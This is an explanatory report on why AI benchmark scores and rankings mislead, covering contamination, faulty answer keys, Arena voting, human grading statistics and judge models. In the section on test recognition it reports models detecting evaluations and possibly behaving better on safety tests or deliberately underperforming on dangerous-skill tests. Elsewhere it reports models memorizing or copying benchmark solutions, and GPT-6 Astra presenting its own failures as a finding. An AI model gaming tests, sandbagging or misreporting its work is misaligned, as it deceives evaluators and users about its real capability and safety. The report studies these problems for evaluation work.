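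Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, while absolute scores do not. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* recounts. *ImageNot* (2024) trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on a deliberately different dataset, and they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, a benchmark can help researchers choose the better method even if nobody can say what a score of 76 percent means.

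Sühr and colleagues accept this defence for models trained on the same data, but reply that it does not make a score a measurement of intelligence or justify comparing models with people. *ImageNot* similarly warns that stable rankings do not show that scores are valid measures of capability.

Hardt himself says that the stability is weaker for language models, because developers train them on different data and some models have been trained more on the kind of task in a test. Zhang (2026) reports a comparison of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings averaged 0.52. This statistic is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there were no ties, two benchmarks disagreed about which model was better in 24 percent of pairs on average.

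Combining many tasks into one ranking also creates problems, which Hardt compares to those of voting systems. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then join, finishing third and fourth on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads although neither A nor B has changed.

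Hardt proposes correcting for unequal practice by giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks. The table of scores also became "essentially rank one", meaning that one number per model and one per benchmark could almost reproduce it. These results support Hardt's confidence in rankings but weaken the claim that the benchmarks measure different abilities. They also suggest that the overlap between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks may not come only from flaws in their design.

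Training a model before testing it measures the model's potential, but most users need to know how the released version performs. A ranking also doesn't show how well any of the models performs. A hospital that knows which of ten models writes the best discharge summaries still does not know whether that model is safe enough to use.

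## What can raise a score without raising quality?

A model's benchmark score can rise without the model getting better at the tasks the benchmark represents. The best-known cause is contamination, where the training data contains test items or close copies of them. Mistakes in the answer key can also raise or lower a score, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use. The standard error of a score does not account for any of these effects.

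### How test items reach the training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where most benchmarks are also available. A crawler can pick up a benchmark's files or a forum thread discussing its hardest questions. Software benchmarks are especially exposed when their tasks come from open-source projects, because the bug report, the repair and the release notes are all public. Paraphrases and translations also contain the answers, and a filter that searches for exact matches misses them.

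Some benchmark creators put a canary string, a unique random code, into their files so that developers can filter any document containing it out of their training data. This works only if developers run the filter and everyone who copies the benchmark items also copies the code.

A developer can also gain an undeserved lead without training on test items, for example by trying several private variants of a model on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, and publishing only the best result.

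### How far detection methods can be trusted

The most direct way to check whether a model has learned a skill is a parallel test, a set of new items of the same type and difficulty. A model that has learned the skill should score about the same on the original and new items. In 2024, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, built a parallel test for the GSM8K school mathematics problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading commercial models of the time fell little. Scores tended to fall more for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, which suggests memorization.

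A parallel test is useful only to the extent that it matches the original in difficulty. All the models lost accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, for example, but their order hardly changed. This suggests that the new photographs were harder, since memorization would probably have helped some models much more than others.

An order test checks whether a model was trained on a benchmark file. The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to the items in their published order, then does the same for 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order is no more likely than any other to receive the highest probability, so the test has a known false-alarm rate of 1 in 100. But the evaluator needs token probabilities, which companies may not provide, and the test can miss a model that was trained on the items separately, from different web pages.

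In a completion test, the evaluator gives the model the beginning of an item and checks whether it can supply the rest. A long exact match that includes arbitrary details is convincing evidence that the model has seen the item. A failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can benefit from having seen an item without being able to recite it.

Evaluators can also compare scores on items published before and after the cutoff date of a model's training data. A sudden drop at that date suggests contamination, though the later items may be harder, and developers do not always disclose the date. Only two of these methods, parallel tests and date comparisons, estimate how many points a model gained from contamination, and none can show that a benchmark is free of it.

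### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 answer keys, or 5 percent, are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 95 percent. More generally,

score = (1 − e) × a + e × g

where e is the share of wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on the other items, and g is how often its answers match the wrong keys. For the perfect model, a is 1 and g is 0. Now suppose a second model answers 98 percent of the sound items correctly and has memorized 80 percent of the wrong keys. It scores 0.931 + 0.04, or 97.1 percent, and beats the perfect model.

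Even without contamination, a weaker model may match a wrong key because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it. If two models score 95 and 94 percent on this benchmark, the gap is five items, and the 25 wrong keys could easily account for it.

Models can help find errors in answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right, and checked those questions against the original exam materials. In one high-school exam, two of the 25 multiple-choice keys were wrong, so a perfect model would have scored 92 percent on that part. One key had swapped two of the three sampling methods that students had to name in order. The other low-scoring questions were mostly hard or depended on an image. This method cannot find the errors that raise scores, because it does not flag a question when several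 models match its wrong key.

### What was wrong with Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it because leading models were scoring above 90 percent on older tests such as MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Scale AI reports that reviewers removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web and replaced some of them with questions from a backup pool. Other researchers then began to report ambiguous questions and wrong answers in the set.

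*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked the whole set. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts made the final decisions and accepted 668 items unchanged. Another 1,143 had faults that experts could repair without changing what the items tested, such as a missing assumption, an incomplete answer or a misprinted formula. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

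These figures include faults in the explanations, which do not affect a model's score, and "uncertain" items, which may be correct, so they do not show that three quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been faulty, so the original benchmark had understated what the models could do. Some caution is reasonable because models' answers were part of the evidence for the repairs, which may have favoured versions that models find easier, and because the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops its own models.

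HLE-Diamond is a separate revision of HLE by its original creators, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, describes it as a refined version and replaced HLE with it in its combined index in October 2026. Zhai and colleagues published the detailed record of the original's faults.

The best scores on HLE-Diamond were 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Both scored 78 percent on the reasoning half, so Claude's lead came entirely from the knowledge half, where it scored 58 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 50 percent. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the questions are not private, so models may still learn the answers. Better answer keys do not prevent this contamination.

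### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to show which model is better. Errors in the answer key can cause saturation at scores well below 100 percent. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the best models had saturated it.

The usual response is to keep only the hard items. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, had 70 questions in its second version. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This spreads out the scores, but with only 40 questions left, the 3-point gap between the top two models (72 and 69 percent) is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

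Selecting hard questions also concentrates answer-key errors, because a question with a wrong key looks hard. Suppose 10 of 500 questions have wrong keys and an evaluator drops the 400 that every model gets right. If no model's answers match the wrong keys, all 10 questions remain among the last 100, and the error rate rises from 2 to 10 percent.

Another response is to change the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four closely related tasks. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on single attempts, but only 80.5 to 92.4 percent when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Much of this drop is expected, because a model with a 97 percent chance of success will succeed four times in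 a row only 89 percent of the time if the attempts are independent. But the stricter rule also widened the gap between the best and worst of the five from 2 points to 12, a difference that a user who relies on a model every day will notice.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination and faulty scoring both affected SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a resolved issue in an open-source Python project. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the repair, and must write a change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, three engineers to a task, to remove vague descriptions and unfair tests.

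The review missed many faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task asked for a program to read type hints, but its tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features the task did not describe. For example, one task described only the last of three problems that the repair had fixed.

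The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was already 80.9 percent. The audit also left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it would have missed most tests that are too lenient.

OpenAI found signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. If memorization explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. The true effect could be smaller, because some successes may have been lucky guesses, or larger, because memorization may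 also have helped with tasks that had no faults.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models for up to 15 turns per task and test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini produced the new line of code and its line number from only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used a judge model to check the strongest cases. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points each gained as a result.

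OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. In February 2026 it stopped reporting them, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. That recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. In separate reviews, AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks and engineers found 249. An outside programmer who audited the whole set reports in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable.

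The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent, or 587 of 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If the lower count of 200 is right, it passed at least 56. Some of these passes probably came from lenient tests that accept incomplete repairs, a fault the engineers found in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Others may have come from memorized solutions or lucky guesses about what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

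### When a model recognizes a test

Even a new benchmark with a perfect answer key can give misleading scores if the model behaves differently on tests than in ordinary use. Test prompts are often tidier than real requests and may describe unlikely situations, which can help a model recognize them as tests. On the "edit_only" task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model expected a test, but this doesn't show that it would have written different code for a user.

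*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.83), compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the figure is not a guide to current systems. The researchers also asked models directly whether they were being tested, so the results don't show how often models make this distinction unprompted or act on it.

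A model that can recognize safety tests may score better on them than it behaves in real use. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5 percent of the conversations it takes to be real and in none it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of test conversations, it will fail in 1 percent of them (0.2 × 5). Users would still get dangerous advice 5 percent of the time, provided the model never mistakes them for testers. On a test of a dangerous skill, a model could instead deliberately do worse than it can. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real conversations, and can compare the results with records of actual use.

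### Private and renewed items

Keeping test items private makes it harder for models to memorize them. Private test sets or hidden answers now account for 60 percent of Artificial Analysis's index. But when a commercial model runs on its developer's servers, each test sends the questions there, so they are not completely secret.

Private items can also have wrong answer keys, and outsiders can't look for them. The audits of HLE and both SWE-bench versions were possible because researchers could read the items. Publishing a sample helps a little, because readers can judge the style and difficulty of the items, but they still can't check the rest. Artificial Analysis released part of its knowledge test, selected so that models score about the same on it as on the private part. Kelly and colleagues released about 20 percent of their prompts.

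It is also hard to tell what effect keeping tests private has had. When Artificial Analysis moved to the new index, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. At least part of this increase came from the new tests being harder, since the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and a set of scientific computing tasks, neither of which is private. Open models may also have been doing well on public tests by memorizing them.

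Evaluators who regularly renew a test can publish old items while testing on new ones. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from the latest Japanese certification exams in finance. In early versions, the software that converted exam papers into test items treated numbered statements within a question as the answer options, and left phrases such as "continued on the next page" in the text. Human reviewers had to catch these errors, so each renewal takes some of their time.

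Updating a test also makes progress harder to measure, because a rise in scores may only reflect easier items. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems on two versions of a test from METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A system whose result was twice another's on the old version had a result about 2.3 times as high on the new one, with a 95 percent interval from 2.0 to 2.6. The revision had apparently stretched the scale. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent change in scale would require testing about 23 to 31 systems on both versions, which is difficult once developers have withdrawn the older models.

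### NIST's sequestered tests

A third party can hold the test items and run the tests. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which outside organizations contribute datasets that are not available to anyone else. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them all on the same data with the same scoring. It plans to publish each model's name and scores with a measure of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos.

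This arrangement addresses contamination better than a developer's own private test, because the developer neither holds the items nor calculates the score. The test can also use data that a hospital, for example, could not publish. But NIST protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret, so a second team can't obtain the items and repeat the test. NIST can run a model again and get the same score, but it would get the same score even if 5 percent of the answer keys were wrong, and no outsider could notice the errors.

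A second institution could check the answer keys and rerun some of the tests under the same confidentiality rules. NIST could also publish retired items with the models' saved outputs, so that others could rescore the answers. The programme's road map includes neither step. NIST warns that results from so few datasets may not carry over to new data, and a buyer who cannot see the items has little basis for judging how closely they resemble the buyer's work.

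## Can human judgement serve as the standard?

When a task has no answer key, evaluators usually ask people how good the outputs are. People also write the answer keys and check the automated scorers, so many scores that look mechanical depend on human judgement. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which Microsoft teams adding language models to their software reported that manual testing took 76.6 percent of their effort. Human graders can notice faults that no program checks for, but they also miss mistakes, disagree with one another and change their minds.

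### Rating scales, checklists and pairwise choices

A grader using a rating scale makes an absolute judgement, such as a mark from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The grader has to decide what each number means and apply it consistently. If one doctor gives a discharge summary a 3 and another gives it a 4, they may agree about the summary and differ only in how they use the scale. Scales are also little help when the quality is hard to define. Google's NotebookLM produces podcasts from scripts that a language model writes. According to van der Maden and colleagues, its developers found both yes-or-no ratings and rating scales inadequate for judging whether a podcast was entertaining.

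A checklist, or rubric, replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. For example, a grader might check whether a medical summary gives the right dose of apixaban and whether it mentions the patient's allergy. These questions need less interpretation, and the answers show what went wrong. But someone has to choose and weight the criteria, and a summary can meet all of them and still be confusing to read.

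In a pairwise choice, the grader only says which of two outputs is better. This requires no stable scale, and people can often see a difference between two texts that they would give the same mark. But the result is purely relative, so the summary a doctor prefers may still be dangerous. Comparing every pair also takes more judgements. Ten models form 45 pairs, so comparing their summaries of 200 notes takes 9,000 choices, while rating each summary once takes 2,000 ratings.

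### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can agree most of the time without sharing any view of quality. Suppose doctors A and B each pass 90 percent of summaries. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both pass a summary 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree on 82 percent of summaries by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

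κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the doctors mark 100 summaries with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 85 | 5 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 |

The two doctors agree on 90 summaries, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. This is much lower than 90 percent because, as the table shows, doctor B fails only five of the ten summaries that doctor A fails. That is a concern for a hospital that wants its graders to catch bad summaries.

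Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If both doctors passed half of the summaries and still agreed on 90 percent, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80. The statistic that Bean and colleagues used in their review of 445 benchmark papers treats every possible answer as equally likely, so it would give 0.80 in both cases. Evaluators should publish the full table along with kappa. They should also give a confidence interval, because 100 summaries are too few to estimate kappa precisely. In the original example, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77.

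For rating scales, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. All of these statistics measure reliability, so two graders who share a bias can still have a kappa of 1.

### What a disagreement can mean

Graders may disagree because one of them made a mistake. A tired doctor might pass a summary with the wrong apixaban dose, then correct the mark as soon as a colleague points out the error. Averaging the marks reduces such errors if they are independent. If each doctor's marks have a random error of 1 point on a five-point scale, the average of four doctors' marks has an error of 0.5 points.

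Averaging scores does not help when the graders lack expertise. Suppose a summary tells a patient on apixaban to keep taking ibuprofen, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. Ten graders without medical training would probably all pass it, so their average would be stable but wrong. One pharmacist would be better than a hundred more untrained graders.

Some disagreements reflect different values. Two doctors who know all the facts may disagree about how bluntly a summary should describe a poor prognosis. If half the graders give a blunt summary 5 points and half give it 1, the average of 3 suggests a mediocre summary, though no grader thought it was mediocre. The hospital should report the two groups separately or decide in advance whose preference counts. Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. One grader may treat a missing appointment as a serious omission while another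 thinks appointments fall outside the task, and a clearer guideline would resolve the disagreement.

An evaluator can investigate why graders disagree by giving them some of the same outputs twice. Graders who contradict their own earlier marks are making random errors, while those who repeat their marks but differ from their colleagues probably have different knowledge, standards or values. Showing them the relevant evidence should resolve most factual disputes but not disputes about values.

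### Criteria change during grading

People often discover what they want from a model's outputs by reading them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" after studying nine practitioners who used a tool for building automated graders. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define the criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list beforehand.

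van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. They found that teams gradually move from informal impressions, or "vibe checks", to systematic tests. The paper defends the informal stage as a necessary response to unpredictable outputs and argues that researchers should support it. Interviews can show how teams describe their work, but they do not measure how much the changing criteria affected any scores.

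The effect could be large. Suppose a doctor grades 100 summaries from model A and then 100 from model B. Partway through, she notices that some summaries leave the warning symptoms until the last line, and she starts failing them for it. Model B will look worse even if both models do this equally often. Shuffling the summaries together would spread the change evenly between the models, but the early and late marks would still follow different standards.

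Researchers who analyse interviews have a routine for this problem, which van der Maden and colleagues followed. Two of them independently labelled the themes in three interviews, compared their labels and agreed on a shared set of definitions. An evaluator can do the same with a pilot batch of outputs, then settle the guideline and grade a fresh batch. If a serious new fault appears later, the evaluator can add it to the guideline and regrade everything. This procedure fits the official advice to define the construct in advance, as long as the pilot outputs do not count towards the final score.

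### Preference and correctness

If a hospital wants to know which of two summaries patients would rather receive, the patients' choices are what it is trying to measure. The patients may be unrepresentative or careless, but no separate fact could show that most of them were wrong about what they prefer. If the hospital wants to know whether a summary gives the right dose, the standard is the discharge note. Graders' opinions are then only evidence, and they can be wrong even when all the graders agree.

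Many evaluations mix preferences with judgements about whether an answer works. A user who votes for the more helpful of two answers is stating a preference, but "helpful" also implies that the advice will work. The voter may be unable to check that, and may choose a wrong answer because it sounds more confident than the right one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards based on votes measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users with typical questions, not performance on long tasks with real consequences. This is a fair limit on what the votes can show, but people choosing a chatbot for everyday questions may want to know what typical users prefer.

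### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has collected such votes since 2023. Anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one of them or declare a tie. A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every language model a rating R and assumes that

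P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two language models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance of winning, 200 points means 76 percent, and 400 points means 91 percent. Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. With only two language models, if A wins 64 of 100 votes, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would not change them.

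The method needs far fewer votes than a full set of pairwise comparisons because it can estimate how two language models compare without any direct votes between them. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76 percent of the time. That prediction can be wrong if C is especially good at the kind of task where A is weak, because a single rating for each language model can't represent differences between tasks.

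Wang points out that two versions of one language model may behave so similarly that a direct comparison between them is very precise, while comparisons with other language models are noisier. Arena combines all the votes, so a single error bar for each language model cannot describe both levels of precision. Messing adds that Arena's published intervals account for the sampling of votes but not for some other sources of variation.

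### Length and style

Voters tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted replies. In August 2024, Arena's operators tried to separate this preference from the rest of the rating. They added the differences in length, headings, lists and bold text between the two replies to the Bradley–Terry model, which then estimated how much each feature contributed to winning. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, smaller models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

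Such an adjustment is hard to interpret because a longer reply may win by including something useful, so removing the effect of length can also remove some real quality. The unadjusted rating measures more directly which replies people chose, while the adjusted one estimates which they would have chosen if the replies had looked alike.

Developers can also design a model to please voters. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation came second on Arena. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

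### Private variants and unequal access

That same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. They combined data from several sources, covering two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena had let some developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 variants in one month.

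Choosing the best of many scores produces the same winner's curse that affects benchmark leaderboards. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer who tests only one variant doesn't get this advantage. It should fade if the published rating rests mainly on votes collected after the choice. If the variants really differ, the developer also makes a lasting gain by finding the one voters like most, though that gain may reflect style more than accuracy.

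The paper's other complaint is that Arena's data was shared unevenly. Google's models received an estimated 19.2 percent of the data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. One reason is that Arena showed some companies' models far more often. Models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's votes, about ten times the maximum for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model is no longer tested against new models or on new kinds of prompt, which makes its rating harder to compare with current ones.

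Developers can train on the prompts and votes they receive. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena pointed out in its reply that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts scored by a judge model. The experiment therefore does not show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

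Arena also replied that every developer was free to submit more models, and that one company's decision to run more tests did not make the process unfair to others. It said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public could not use those models. Open access would answer the charge of favouritism if all developers knew about the policy, but Singh and colleagues dispute that they did. It would not remove the statistical bias, because the best of 27 scores is too high even if every developer can submit 27 variants. Their paper recommends permanently publishing every score and limiting each developer to a small number of private variants at a time, such as three.

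Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they began the project when they noticed that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and the case for publishing every score does not depend on it.

### Two votes out of 57,477

First place on a leaderboard can depend on very few votes, even when nobody has manipulated them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly. In a historical Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003 percent) made two versions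 of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

This is a worst case, since two votes removed at random would almost never change the leader. The result also reflects how close the top two models were more than the quality of the voting. When Huang and colleagues applied the same test to 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 (0.015 percent) changed the top team. The reasonable conclusion is that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, which a good confidence interval would also show. Intervals do not completely solve the problem, however, because in some of the datasets a model that was the sole leader even after allowing for uncertainty lost that status when a few votes were removed.

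Rankings were much more stable on MT-bench, where expert graders compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain the difference. But MT-bench included only six models, and with fewer models the top two are less likely to be nearly tied.

### Experts grading real work

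Visitors to Arena judge short replies to their own questions. Professionals can do the much longer job of judging whether a model has done a piece of work properly. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and rated the model's work better, as good or worse.

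On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6 percent of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2, and much stronger models have appeared since. The human graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, which would be a kappa of 0.42 if there were only two possible verdicts, both equally common. Individual verdicts are therefore quite noisy, but the average over hundreds of comparisons is much less so.

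The choice of occupations has also drawn criticism. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting fields by their share of the economy is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and biology. Both choices are defensible because the original benchmark is meant to cover work across the main sectors of the economy, while theirs is meant to cover the work for which companies are most likely to buy an expensive model.

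Results also depend heavily on how large each task is. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best system scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, a month after Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6 percent on GDPval. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best score had risen to 16.1 percent by July 2026, with Claude Fable 5.

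Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help. Staff then graded the work by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's.

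Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report with that mistake could meet many criteria for layout and clarity and still be unusable. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

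A second round, in November, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

With so few tasks, hand grading can separate two models only if the gap between them is large. Suppose the difference between two models varied across 11 tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average gap would be 7.5 points, and the 95 percent interval would extend about 17 points either side, so even a 15-point lead could be due to chance. Epoch's results also reflect one employer's standards. Those standards are the right ones for judging whether Epoch could hand over its own work, because Epoch decides what it will accept. Another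 company would need its own staff to grade its own tasks, and would have to repeat the grading whenever a new model came out.

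## Can one model grade another model's output?

A judge model could grade all 10,000 of the hospital's discharge summaries, which would take a doctor 1,000 hours, and could do the same for every new model. But judge models make errors, some of which favour particular models. An evaluator can correct for these errors only after people have labelled enough outputs to show how often the judge is wrong.

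### From prompt to verdict

To grade a summary, evaluation software fills in a prompt template with instructions, the original discharge note, the summary and a standard. The standard can be a reference answer, such as the doctors' list of ten key facts, or a rubric. The prompt might ask the judge whether the summary gives the right dose of apixaban, and tell it to explain its reasoning before writing PASS or FAIL on the last line. A program reads that line and records 1 for PASS or 0 for FAIL.

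This last step, parsing, can go wrong. If the judge writes "This would pass except for the dose", a program that searches for the word "pass" will wrongly record a pass. The judge may also reach its length limit before giving a verdict. If 3 percent of verdicts are unreadable and the software counts them as failures, a model whose summaries are all good will score 97 percent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judge models, therefore treats parsing failures and how the software handles them as part of a judge's reliability.

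In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator gives the grading model two summaries and asks which is better. The evaluator then reports a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's summaries win.

A judge model that has the list of key facts only has to compare two texts, but without the list it needs to know what matters medically. Supporters of judge models point out that recognizing a good answer can be easier than writing one. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the two skills are probably related, so it is doubtful that a model that is bad at a task can judge it well.

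Giving the grader specific criteria seems to help. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared automated scores for medical answers with physicians' scores. The correlation was 0.54 for a grader with a rubric and 0.26 for a plain judge model. The lower correlation was not significantly different from zero.

### Position, length and a judge's own output

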